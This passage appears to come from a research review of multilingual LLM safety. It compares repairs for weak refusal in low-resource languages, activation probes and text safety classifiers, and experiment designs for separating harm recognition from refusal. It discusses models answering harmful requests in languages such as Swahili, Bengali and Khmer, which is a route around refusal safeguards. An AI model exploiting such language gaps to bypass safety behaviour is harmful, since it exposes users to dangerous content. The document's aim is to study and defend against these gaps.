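General ability mostly held up. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, multilingual MMLU accuracy went from 49.4% to 49.2%. Ability has to be checked separately, because safety results can barely change even when it drops. In the smallest Llama, leaving out the term that protects ordinary ability had almost no effect on the rate of unsafe answers (17.3% instead of 17.5%), but accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test fell from 18.4% to 11.0%.

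In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) edit about 3% of a model's parameters. They first find the attention heads, small units within an attention layer, that matter most for simple tasks in each language, such as naming a country's capital. They also train a copy of the model to give harmful answers, then subtract the resulting weight changes from the original model, only at those heads. The method needs translated task data for each language and a set of harmful questions with answers.

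Soteria subtracts the effects of harmful training from a model's weights. This could strengthen refusal, but it could also make the model worse at writing harmful text. Orgad and colleagues found that refusing and writing harmful text rely on largely different weights. Since either effect could explain Soteria's success, that success is poor evidence about whether the model had recognised the harm.

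The results also provide little evidence about the gap between languages. In a version that edits the same heads for every language, Llama 3.1's average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 42% to 19% in the five high-resource languages and from 39% to 23% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Llama 3.1 therefore had no low-resource gap before the edit. Qwen 2 had one, and the edit widened it from about 8 points to 13. The paper's text gives much higher starting rates for low-resource languages, often above 60%, which don't match its table. Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, hardly changed, but the paper doesn't break them down by language.

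### Reading activations and reading text

A classifier that reads a model's activations can test for harm recognition without changing the model. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) finds activations that are similar across languages and across text, images and audio, and trains a harm classifier on them. It reports accurate detection in low-resource languages. If such a classifier flags a request that the model answers, the activations for that request contained usable information about harm, so a complete recognition failure is unlikely.

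The evidence is stronger when the classifier is simple, because a powerful one may do some of the recognising itself. Aziz and colleagues compared OMNIGUARD with their own much simpler classifiers, using the same high-resource data and the same few examples from each target language. The simpler classifiers did about as well or better, especially in Qwen. Their best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933 on MultiJail, which native speakers translated. The information about harm is therefore fairly easy to read, although the classifiers may still rely partly on alarming vocabulary.

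PolyGuard, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a separate safety classifier for 17 languages. It reads the text of a conversation, not the chat model's activations. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a similar tool called MrGuard, which writes out its reasoning before classifying the text. According to the review, this reasoning improved average F1 by more than 15% across eight languages. For protecting users, it may not matter much whether a classifier reads text or activations, though only a text classifier works with a closed model. The difference matters much more as evidence about the cause, because a text classifier that detects harm in Khmer shows only that the text contains the information, not that the chat model recognized it.

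A text classifier is still useful as a check on the translation. Suppose that a model answers a harmful request in Khmer.

| Text classifier | Classifier on the model's activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects harm | Detects harm | The model has some information about the harm but doesn't act on it, or registers it too weakly |
| Detects harm | Misses it | The model failed to recognise harm that is present in the text |
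| Misses it | Detects harm | The chat model handles Khmer better than the text classifier does |
| Misses it | Misses it | The translation may be bad, or both may handle Khmer poorly |

The second row is the most useful, because low scores on activations alone could come from either a recognition failure or a garbled translation. Testing both classifiers on harmless requests would also be essential, because a classifier that flags all Khmer text would detect every harmful Khmer request without recognizing harm.

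### From cure to cause

A successful repair shows that the change was enough to restore refusal, but not that the model had lacked what the repair added. In the earlier invented example, where the threshold is higher in Yoruba, harmful requests score as high as in English, but the model refuses only a quarter of them. Training that raised those scores well above the threshold would widen the separation and restore nearly all the refusals. Poor separation still wouldn't have caused the failure, because separation was as good as in English before the training. Similarly, the results of the separability training described earlier can't alone show that poor separation caused the weak refusal.

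A small edit that reduces harmful answers in many languages is consistent with a shared mechanism, such as the safety neurons that Zhang and colleagues found to be shared by English and other languages. But it doesn't prove that one exists, because any change that makes the model more likely to refuse would have the same effect.

Measurements before and after the repair could distinguish between these possibilities. Harm recognition should be measured at the end of the request, before the template tokens, where the measurement is less likely to reflect refusal.

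| Measurement in the repaired language | Better recognition | Corrected score shift | Repaired link from harm to refusal | More refusal of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation on hard negatives | Rises | Little change | Little change | Little change or falls |
| Harmfulness scores of harmful requests | Probably rise | Rise, or the threshold falls | Little change | May rise along with those of harmless requests |
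| Refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful | Stays low | Stays fairly low | Stays low | Rises |

Researchers should retrain the probe in the language concerned after the repair, because the repair may move the harm signal to a different direction. The old probe could then miss the signal even though the model still recognizes harm.

Copying activations between models would be a more direct test. A researcher could record the repaired model's activations on the tokens of a harmful Swahili request and insert them into the original model at the same layer and positions, while the original model computes its own activations for the template tokens. If the original model then refused, the repair had probably improved the information the model passes on from the request. If it still complied, the repair had probably made its important change in later processing. The test also needs harmless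 requests, and it works best when the repair has changed the model little enough that the two models' activations are still compatible.

Existing studies report only some of these measurements. Oppong and colleagues likewise call for multilingual evaluation that goes beyond refusal rates and translated benchmarks.

| Repair | Data added in the target language | Harmless refusal rate in main results | Internal comparison |
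|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Hu and colleagues | Translated requests with safe and unsafe answers | No | Reward gap before and after; plot of safe and unsafe answers in Swahili |
| Bu and colleagues | Translated prompts | No | Similarity between languages before and after |
| Liang and colleagues | Translated harmful and harmless prompts | No | Overlap of safety neurons before the edit |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Translated tasks | No | Important heads before the edit |
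| Aziz and colleagues | 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts | Yes | Scores before the repair; failures split by whether the gate flagged the request |

The internal comparisons are less informative than they look. Zhao, Hu and colleagues trained the model to widen the reward gap in other languages, and Bu and colleagues trained theirs to make translations similar, so improvement on those measures mainly confirms that the training worked. The plot of Swahili answers shows that the repaired model distinguishes safe from unsafe answers more clearly, which is a different task from recognising a harmful request.

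Aziz and colleagues' few-shot gate is the only one of these repairs with a reported refusal rate on harmless requests for each low-resource language. Those rates show that its gains are mostly selective. Zhao, Hu and colleagues and Bu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could run the same check on their repairs. They could start with matched harmless requests in Swahili and Bengali, reviewed by native speakers.
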